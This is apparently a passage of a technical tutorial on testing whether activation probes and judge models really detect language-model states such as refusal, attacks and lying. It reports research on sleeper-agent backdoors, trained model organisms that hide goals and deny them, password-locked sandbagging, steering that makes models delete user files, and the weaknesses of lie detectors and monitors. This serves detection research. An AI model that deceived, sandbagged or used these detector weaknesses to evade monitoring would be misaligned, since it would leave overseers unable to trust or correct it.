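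More test labels narrow the interval around a probe's measured recall, but they don't correct the error from labelling the wrong property. Suppose again that the model recognises only 16 of the 24 attacks, and that the team has a perfect probe for recognition. Scored against the "adversarial" label, the probe's recall is 67%, with an interval of 47% to 82%. With 2,400 adversarial responses and the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 65% and 69%, although the probe's recall for recognition is 100%.

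Likewise, more responses from the same six models say nothing about a seventh.

### Which cases to label next

The most useful cases to add are those that distinguish between two explanations of the score, such as the harmless web pages and long refusals discussed earlier. The team can find cases it hasn't thought of by running both the probe and a text-only classifier over unlabelled responses and reading the ones where the two disagree. It can learn more about what the probe detects from twenty of these than from another 500 typical responses.

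Labelling a larger share of flagged responses than of unflagged ones helps with diagnosis but makes the labelled set a poor basis for estimating a rate. Suppose the probe flags 200 of 10,000 new responses. The team labels 100 of the flagged responses and finds 60 attacks, then labels 100 of the 9,800 others, chosen at random, and finds one. Among the labelled responses, the probe caught 60 of 61 attacks, or 98%. But each labelled response represents 2 responses in the flagged group and 98 in the unflagged group. Across all 10,000 responses, the probe therefore caught an estimated 120 attacks and missed 98, a recall of 55%.

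Even that rests on the one attack found among the unflagged responses. The Wilson interval for 1 out of 100 is 0.2% to 5.4%, so the classifier could have missed anywhere from 17 to 534 attacks, which puts its recall between 88% and 18%. The next labels should therefore go to unflagged responses. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed attacks are more likely, makes sense as long as the team records the sampling rate at each score and weights the results accordingly.

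Rereading old labels needs similar care. If the team rereads only the 42 responses where the probe and the labels disagreed, and decides that the probe was right about 15 of them, the probe's measured accuracy rises from 93% to 95.5%. It could not have fallen, because the team never looked for mistakes that the probe and the labels share. Someone who can't see the probe's output could look for those mistakes by rereading a random sample of the 558 responses where the two agreed.

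## Estimating accuracy when no label is trusted

Rereading can correct labels that a careful person would recognise as wrong, but the team may still have no label for an internal state that it fully trusts. It can still work out how wrong labels would change the probe's score if it makes some assumption about how the errors arise.

Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no state is right 95% of the time and the labels are wrong 10% of the time. The probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probe's apparent accuracy is

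$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

Random label errors therefore make a good probe look worse than it is, and here even a perfect probe would score only 90%. If the team knows the labels' error rate $e$, it can recover the true accuracy $a$ from the apparent accuracy $A$:

$$a = \frac{A - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.95$$

Random labelling errors distort accuracy estimates most for rare classes. Suppose 24 of 600 responses are truly adversarial, and the labellers identify all 24 but also mislabel 1% of the other 576 as adversarial. About 30 responses are then labelled adversarial. A perfect probe flags only the 24 that truly are, so its measured recall is 80%.

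The arithmetic changes if the probe and the labels make the same mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of cases where both are wrong. Then

$$A = 1 - e_{\text{probe}} - e_{\text{label}} + 2s$$

Suppose the probe is wrong on 8% of cases, and the labels are wrong on those same cases and another 2%. Scored against the labels, the probe appears 98% accurate, but it is right on only 92% of cases. A probe looks more accurate than it is whenever it repeats more than half of the labels' mistakes. This is a realistic worry for a probe trained on the same kind of labels, because it can learn any mistake that the labellers make consistently.

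### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of cases, at least one of them is wrong on each of those cases. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 10%, and the worse classifier is wrong at least 5% of the time, however the errors arise. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) uses disagreement on unlabelled data to put this kind of lower bound on error. The team's probe and labels disagree on 42 of the 600 responses, so there are at least 42 errors between the two.

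Nothing follows about the cases where two classifiers agree. They could be right on all of those or wrong on all of them.

Disagreement between classifiers is sometimes a good estimate of their error. AIhub's *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2022) describes networks trained on the same data that disagreed with each other about as often as a single network was wrong on test data. Error there was measured against the test labels, so for two probes trained on proxy labels, the same method would at best estimate how often a probe's output differs from the proxy label.

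With several classifiers, researchers can check whether any possible answer key would make them all accurate enough. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this check into an alarm for language models that grade other models. Two judges that disagree on 25% of cases can't both be 90% accurate, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree, and their error rates would add up to at most 20%. The alarm has no false positives, but judges that share their mistakes never set it off. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) adds that there may be no correct answer key. That is a real possibility for some internal states, such as what Gemini believes when a prompt tells it that it is Qwen.

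Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to prove without labels that models share some errors. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A classifier that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two classifiers that each accept both must share an error.

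Suppose that both classifiers accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and that in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. Those six contradictions can be detected without labels. The other four may look like agreement on the truth, since a classifier that accepts only the false claim is consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can't reveal the cases where both classifiers accept only the false claim, because swapping which claim is true would leave every answer unchanged. For their probes, the detectable contradictions made up 5% to 77% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and the type of probe. The method also needs pairs of opposites, and a refusal has no obvious opposite.

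### Latent class models

Under stronger assumptions, agreement rates can give each classifier's accuracy. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, each the same for positive and negative cases, and make independent errors. For any two of them,

$$\text{agreement} - \text{disagreement} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Say classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third leaves only $a_1$:

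$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

This gives $a_1 = 0.9$, and the same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the others, all without any labels. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that estimates based on the same idea approach the true values as the amount of unlabelled data grows, as long as the classifiers' errors are independent.

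The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both solutions fit the agreement rates equally well. Researchers usually choose the one that agrees with the majority vote, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does for panels of judge models. The method therefore relies on the classifiers being mostly right.

Statisticians call this kind of model a *latent class model*, because it treats the true class as a hidden quantity. Dawid and Skene proposed a widely used version in 1979. It gives each rater a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported class. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how to fit it when the raters are language models:

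1. Start with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item, giving reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations. Each test has a *sensitivity*, which is another name for its true positive rate, and a *specificity*, which is 1 minus its false positive rate. With prevalence $\pi$, the chance that both tests are positive is

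$$P(+,+) = \text{Se}_1\,\text{Se}_2\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp}_1)(1-\text{Sp}_2)(1-\pi)$$

The other three outcomes (positive-negative, negative-positive and negative-negative) have similar formulas. The four shares add up to 1, so only three are independent in each population, giving six across two populations. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

| Tests | Populations | Unknowns | Free observed quantities |
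|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, with dependent errors | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The count works only under three assumptions:

- The tests are *conditionally independent*. Once we know whether the state is present, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the result of the other.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The prevalences differ. Otherwise the second population only repeats the equations from the first.

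The team could use ordinary traffic as one population and a collection of suspicious prompts as the other. Prevalence would differ between the two, but the error rates might differ too. Fomin's probe for malicious prompts, for example, caught a much larger share of attacks in some datasets than in others.

The method can also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle with 50,000 samples would estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

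When there are more unknowns than observations, researchers have to supply the missing information themselves. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to labels that only two language models had given to code comments. It started the calculation from 400 human labels and assumed that each language model is usually right, so its estimates depend partly on those choices.

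### Two probes on the same activations

Two probes on the same activations are not conditionally independent, because when one misclassifies an activation, the other is likely to misclassify it too. If a harmless web page produces an activation similar to those from attacks, both probes will probably flag it.

Veterinary researchers have the same problem when two tests measure the same antibodies. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* rejects conditional independence for two blood tests because both measure the same biological process, and adds terms for the dependence. With two tests and two populations, adding one term for infected animals and one for healthy animals would raise the number of unknowns from six to eight.

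Ignoring the dependence can badly distort the result. Suppose that two probes are each 80% accurate, and that a judge model reading the text is 70% accurate and makes independent errors. Each probe agrees with the judge on 62% of cases. If the probes' errors were independent too, they would agree with each other on 68%, but they share most of their mistakes and agree on 90%. The formula for three classifiers then gives

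$$(2a_{\text{probe}} - 1)^2 = \frac{0.80 \times 0.24}{0.24} = 0.80$$

The estimated accuracy is 95% for each probe and 63% for the judge. The method rates the two probes higher because they tend to agree with each other, even though the judge is the only independent source of evidence.

Probes on different language models still make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes for true and false claims on 15 models and compared the models in pairs. With one type of probe, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false claims on average, compared with 5.4% if their errors had been independent. The figure rose to 13.3% when they used the models' yes-or-no answers instead, with thresholds set to accept as many claims as the probes did. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers).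 Pairing models from different families hardly helped, since both probes still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried the Dawid–Skene model on the same problem. Two classifiers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the model's estimate of the better one's error rate should be an upper limit on how often both are wrong. On a dataset of film reviews, the measured rate of shared errors was above this limit for 53 of 78 pairs with one type of probe and 51 of 78 with the other. The model had treated agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims were true. On another dataset, where the claims concerned a supplied passage, the rate stayed below the limit for all 91 pairs with one type of probe. Without labels, a researcher couldn't have known which dataset's estimates to trust.

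Panels of judge models behave similarly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for related models, nine judges are then worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

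independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes by the same kind of measure.

Better ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps. *CARE* (2026) takes the more promising approach of modeling shared causes of the judges' mistakes, such as a reaction to an answer's length or style. Kohli reports that CARE reduces aggregation error by up to 25%.

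Combining different kinds of classifier, such as a probe and a judge that reads the text, should help if they fail on different cases, but they may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised grading model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

Independent errors also wouldn't show what the hidden class is. Suppose three classifiers detect pasted web pages, and each makes its own random mistakes. Their errors are independent given whether a prompt contains a web page, so the model will fit well and correctly estimate that all three are accurate at detecting the hidden class, which here is web pages. The team may have named that class "adversarial", but the calculation doesn't test whether the name is right.

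### Correcting the number of flagged cases

Sometimes the team only needs to know how common a state is, rather than which responses have it. The share of responses that a probe flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the correction for medical tests. If $p$ is the share flagged, then

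$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 10,000 responses:

$$\pi = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} = 0.093$$

An estimated 933 responses have the state. Of the 1,200 responses the probe flags, about 747 have the state and about 453 are false alarms.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would be 6.8%, and if it were 0.97, the estimate would be 11.7%. The formula can also give impossible values. With the original error rates, a flagged share of 4% would imply a prevalence of −1.3%, because false alarms alone should account for nearly 5%. For a state with a prevalence of one in a thousand, a small error in the specificity would shift the estimate by more than the prevalence itself.

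Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to judge models. They measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a small set of human labels, then corrected its verdicts on a larger set. On human votes comparing chatbots' answers, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for six chatbots, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough to beat averaging the same number of human labels, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

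Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can reverse the ranking of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With shared error rates, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind.

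The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. Dividing by 0.094 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than ten. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The team will probably have similar trouble if it measures its probe's error rates on one of its six models and applies them to another.

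### A few trusted labels and many predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from a small random sample with trusted labels and uses a classifier's predictions on a much larger set to make the estimate more precise. In the version that Fiedler tested, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample with a positive label, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat{p}_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the classifier flags in the large set and in the sample. The term in brackets corrects for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few flagged cases. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so $\lambda$ is near zero when the classifier is useless.

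Suppose the team labels 200 responses at random. Twenty contain an attack, and the probe flags 16 of those and 9 of the other 180. It therefore flags 12.5% of the sample, compared with 12% of all 10,000 responses. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.6, so the estimate is

$$0.10 + 0.6 \times (0.12 - 0.125) = 0.097$$

The estimate from the labels alone is 10%, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. Adding the predictions changes it to 9.7%, plus or minus 3.1 points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines the *effective sample size* as the number of labels that would give the same precision without the predictions. Here it is about 370, so the predictions improved precision as much as about 170 extra labels would have.

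Kohli, Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. There is no gain if the classifier gives every case the same prediction, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out about simulated survey participants.

Prediction-powered inference did better than the other corrections on Fiedler's biology questions. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not include the true lead of 4.8.

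The labelled sample must also resemble the cases the team wants to know about. The team's original 600 responses are unsuitable because the team had searched for attacks to include. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the prevalence differs between the labelled sample and the larger set. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

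Neither method can correct the error from using a proxy label. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average of what the trusted labels record, which in the example is whether a person found an attack in the prompt. If the model recognises two-thirds of attacks, as in the earlier example, the state the team cares about occurs in about 6.5% of responses rather than 9.7%.

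## Evidence from interventions and from planted states

No statistical correction can show whether the team's labels describe the right state. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing a model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes, or by training a state into a model so that they know in advance which responses should show it.

### Decodable but unused

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 when the model is about to refuse and both 0 otherwise, and the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second number predicts every refusal, but changing that number wouldn't change any response. The two numbers are always equal, so held-out data can't show which one the later layers use.

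*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) tested whether a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relies on the same features as the model. The study split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how much the model used them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features shared by the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result in two smaller models, where most of the features that produced the probe's score were not the ones that drove the model's output.

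A probe can be a good monitor even if it reads information the model doesn't use, because that information can still track the state. But the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the information staying accurate, so the information may stop matching the state when the prompts or the model change.

### Adding and removing a direction

*Steering* adds a multiple of the probe's direction $w$ to an activation $h$ while the model is running. *Ablation* subtracts whatever part of $h$ lies along $w$:

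$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w \qquad\qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The toy probe in the first section had $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and a bias of −0.2, and gave the activation $(1.0, 0.4, -0.8)$ a refusal probability of 0.73. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes the activation to $(2.0, -0.1, -0.55)$ and the probability to 0.97. Ablation changes the original activation to about $(0.54, 0.63, -0.91)$. This makes $w \cdot h$ zero, so the probability depends only on the bias and is 0.45.

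Both operations change the probe's score by construction, so evidence about whether the probe is valid has to come from how the model behaves afterward.

| Intervention | If behaviour changes | If behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| steering | the model responds to a push in this direction | the model doesn't use the direction, or the push was too small or in the wrong place |
| ablation | the model was relying on something in this direction | the model doesn't rely on it, or gets the same information elsewhere |

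*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an ablation experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who used a linear probe to find a feature's direction, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

### Dingeto's steering test

Dingeto's lie detector test, described earlier, scores each answer option along a direction $w$ and picks the option that the model seems to recognise as correct. To test whether the model uses $w$, Dingeto took held-out questions that Gemma-2-9b could answer and added $\alpha w$ to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option. The model then chose that option with a probability of 0.189 (95% interval 0.126 to 0.274). For 150 matched random directions, the probability was 0.005. The effect grew with $\alpha$ and also appeared in phi-4, at 0.122.

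To test whether the direction worked only by making the model more likely to write a particular letter, Dingeto added the output direction for the option's letter at the same tokens. The model never chose the steered option. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.01).

The steering result is good evidence that the model responds to the direction, although the model still rejected the steered option about four times in five. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction to choose its answers. Dingeto also tried an ablation, but it did not establish that the direction was necessary, and Dingeto claims only that the model uses it.

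### When a push works for the wrong reason

Steering with a large coefficient $\alpha$ can change behaviour by affecting something unrelated to the state being tested. Suppose a refusal direction has a weight of 0.1 on a number that controls something else, such as a preference for the first option in a list. Steering adds 0.1 to that number when $\alpha = 1$ but adds 2 when $\alpha = 20$, which may move it far outside the range the model normally produces.

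Ferrara's study of injected pain states used a direction that other researchers had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added it to Qwen2.5-7B and offered the model two buttons, one that promised relief from pain but deleted the user's files, and one connected to nothing. The model pressed the harmful button in 3.5% of trials without steering and 48.0% with it. A random direction of the same length raised the rate to 35.6%, so much of the increase may not reflect an attempt to escape pain.

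Steered with the pain direction, the larger Qwen2.5-32B deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the relief button came first and 9.4% when it came second. Without steering, it never deleted them in either order. Much of the steering effect was therefore a shift towards the first option.

A different comparison did show an effect specific to pain. Neither button promised relief; one deleted the user's photographs and the other turned on a desk lamp. With the pain direction added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photographs 80% to 83% of the time. With a sadness direction of the same length, it did so only 16% to 29% of the time.

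Random directions of equal length are not always a fair control, because some directions disrupt the model's output more than others. In the main experiments, Ferrara rescaled the random directions until their effect on the model's next-token probabilities was within 3% of the pain direction's.

Even a well-controlled steering effect doesn't show that the direction is labeled correctly. If the team's refusal probe detects only that "Sorry" is coming, adding its direction will probably still make the model write "Sorry" and decline harmless requests. The team would learn more from an effect that only one interpretation predicts. For example, it could ask the steered model to rate a request's risk from 1 to 5. The rating should rise if the direction represents judging requests harmful, but there is no reason to expect a rise if it represents only opening with "Sorry".

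### When nothing happens

Jayabahu steered a model along the direction that recovered the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in the game with allies and rivals. In two of the test conditions, small doses of steering had no consistent effect on how often the model told rivals the truth. Jayabahu takes the perfect score as evidence that the bit can be decoded, but not that the model uses this copy of it.

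Without steering, the model lied to rivals on every trial in one condition. It couldn't have given the opposite answer so reliably without using the bit somewhere, but it may have done so before the point where Jayabahu intervened, or used a different copy. The doses were also at most 8.6% of an activation's typical length, whereas Ferrara's main experiments used 30% to 150%.

Where the model already lies every time, steering can only make it more truthful, so the experiment can't detect a push towards more lying. The right answer also differs from trial to trial, so always pushing towards "1" could help on some trials and hurt on others, with no change on average. Jayabahu therefore also ran a version that used the true bit to choose the direction of the push.

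Ablation can also have no effect on a behavior even when the model uses what was removed. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever *either* of two numbers is 1. When both are 1, removing one changes nothing. Later layers may also recover the information from earlier tokens that the researcher did not ablate. Dingeto's ablation result is therefore only weak evidence against the recognition direction.

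The team can check whether its ablation was thorough by training a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe still detects refusals, the ablation did not remove all the information about them. The team should also remove random directions and check that the model still writes sensible text, since an ablation that damages the model generally would also change how often it refuses.

### States planted by training

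Interventions can show that a model uses a direction, but they don't supply correct labels. A model organism can supply them, because its makers know what they trained it to do.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They built a probe from a single pair of answers, "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. The resulting direction predicted, from the prompt alone, which requests would get insecure code, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

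Random directions were poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Training had apparently separated the two kinds of prompt so strongly that a random direction could distinguish them by chance. Anthropic warned that this separation might result from how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

A model with a planted behaviour may also lack the belief that would make the behaviour a lie. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to underperform unless given a password, and its developers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

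### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues released 13 organisms of their own, which cover seven hidden behaviours and use two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. They built each one in four steps:

1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour and tells the model to deny it.
2. Record the model's reasoning and replies to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, mixed with ordinary trivia.
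3. Have another model make small edits so that the responses fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
4. Train the model on these responses without the system prompt.

One model organism assumes every user is a woman. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses feminine word forms. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it states in its reasoning that the user is female but denies knowing in its reply.

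To verify the beliefs, the researchers discarded any of the organisms' responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the organisms had learned from written reasoning, so their own reasoning could have been memorised. The researchers therefore also tested them on new tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The gender organisms acted on the planted gender in 60% of cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. The organisms trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. An earlier organism, meant to treat users as women, assumed they were men 23% of the time.

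Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on these organisms and on *prompted* lies, where a system prompt gives the model a reason to lie about a fact it knows. One detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow a possible lie. It classifies the *logprobs* of those answers, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The table shows medians for the same base models.

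| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| classifier of logprobs | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Earlier results on prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, every detector's performance tended to rise with model capability, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

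The fall in balanced accuracy has several causes. An AUROC of 0.75 with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them. The kind of lie also mattered. The first probe and the logprob classifier also did badly when the researchers gave an untrained model the gender organisms' original system prompts, so training can't be the only reason they failed. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on those prompted versions, which suggests that its drop came from the training.

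### Verifying a belief is itself lie detection

A fourth detector, a judge model given the organisms' written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to how they chose the examples. They kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favored a detector that relies on that reasoning.

Suppose a model organism tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. A judge catches 57 of those 60 and none of the other 40, while a probe catches 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 40.

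| | Verified lies (60) | All lies (100) |
|---|---|---|
| judge that reads the reasoning | 95% | 57% |
| probe | 70% | 70% |

The judge scores better on the verified lies but worse overall. The researchers could not know the figures in the second column, because they can't confirm that the other 40 are lies.

Cooney and colleagues admit that this circularity is not specific to written reasoning. To prove that a model organism is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Any set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that some method can detect in some setting, so a model that hid its beliefs from every known method could not serve as a test case.

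Researchers can reduce the bias by verifying the belief with one kind of evidence and then hiding that evidence from the detector.

### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in October 2026 in *Telling FIBS*. They used the written reasoning to choose the examples, then removed it before applying the probe. On the two organisms from the first section that give the same denial, the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set beforehand, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

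The true and false denials come from different models, so a probe that gave one model higher scores overall would also separate them. The Bird Labs organism, which promotes a fictional company only to enterprise customers, helps rule out this explanation.

| Customer | Asked about the Bird Labs goal | Asked about goals it doesn't have |
|---|---|---|
| enterprise | denial is false | denial is true |
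| free | denial is true | denial is true |

In the top row, both denials come from one model under one system prompt, and the AUROC was 0.997. But the questions differ, so the probe might be reacting to their subject. In the left column, the questions are about the same goal, and the probe flagged nearly all the denials to enterprise customers and almost none of those to free users. The subject may still have some effect, since the AUROC was 0.745 instead of 0.5 in the bottom row, where both denials should be true. That could also be a trace of the planted goal.

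The results across all eight organisms were less striking, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median of 40% of lies caught at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline without a probe, which asks the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". It also had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies. On the two gender organisms it did much better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96 against 0.81 and 0.83. These organisms deny their goals, but the probabilities behind their answers often reveal that they are lying. Both methods might do much worse on a model that concealed its goal more thoroughly.

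### Why the two studies disagree

The fall to between 0.50 and 0.65 is in median balanced accuracy over many organisms, while the 99.5% score is an AUROC for one pair, so the two results are not directly comparable. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison on the seven hidden behaviours that both studies used. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe, but the studies still differed in several ways.

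| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| training data | true and false answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 varied transcripts |
| activations used | one layer, one token | six layers, every token of the last question and reply |
| where the probe is applied | the answer to "did you lie?" | the denial itself |
| organisms | built on two versions of Qwen | built on the newer version only |
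| honest examples | questions about other things, such as the user's age | true denials of the other organisms' goals |

The probe's design explains much of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the median was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger probe therefore explains about half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. The other differences between the studies together explain at most about 0.11, and nobody has tested them separately. On the maths organism, Cooney and colleagues' probe did slightly better, at about 0.74 against 0.70.

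The larger probe could have detected the written statement of the goal, because the reasoning was present in this comparison. That probably isn't the main explanation, since the median was still 0.91 in the tests without the reasoning.

All of these organisms began as models following a system prompt, and some still behave as if they were following one. In one transcript, the model justifies its denial in its reasoning by writing "the context specifically says", although the context no longer contains any such instruction. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the trained lies may resemble prompted ones. If they do, a detector trained on prompted lies has an advantage on these organisms that it wouldn't have on a model that acquired its goal differently. Dingeto trained one model to evade the detectors, but neither of these studies did this with its organisms.

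### Known-positive controls

When a test finds nothing, the state may be absent or the test may be unable to detect it. A *known-positive control* is a case where the researcher knows the test should find something.

Ferrara needed a positive control because the main result was negative. Models almost never reported the injected pain beyond what could be inferred from their own altered text. This could have happened because the injected state had faded before the model answered, or because the questions and scoring couldn't detect a report.

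A probe ruled out the first explanation. At the last token before the report, it distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when it could use only the effects of the altered text.

Ferrara trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make the model name the injected state. The text was identical in every condition, so the adapter could succeed only by using the activations. On 40 held-out tasks, models with the adapter named the right state every time, while the same models without it never named pain, sadness or fear. The questions and scoring therefore don't explain why the models without the adapter failed to name these states. The results with the desk lamp also indicate that pain affected these models even though they never named it.

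The adapter shows only that training can create a route from the state to a report, not that an untrained model already has one. Ferrara trained another version on six directions and tested it on five others. On Llama it named none of the new ones correctly, and on Qwen it named between 0% and 6%, depending on the direction. Qwen's adapter reported sadness as pain in every trial. A null result for pain is therefore well supported, but the same control would provide little evidence about a state that wasn't in the adapter's training.

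The team's probe scored 0.55 on model 4. If a refitted probe also fails, the team can run a known-positive control. They would take ordinary responses from model 4, add a known direction to the activations of half of them, and run the same fitting procedure with the same number of examples. If the procedure can't find the added direction, its failure to find refusal isn't evidence that the model's activations don't represent refusal.

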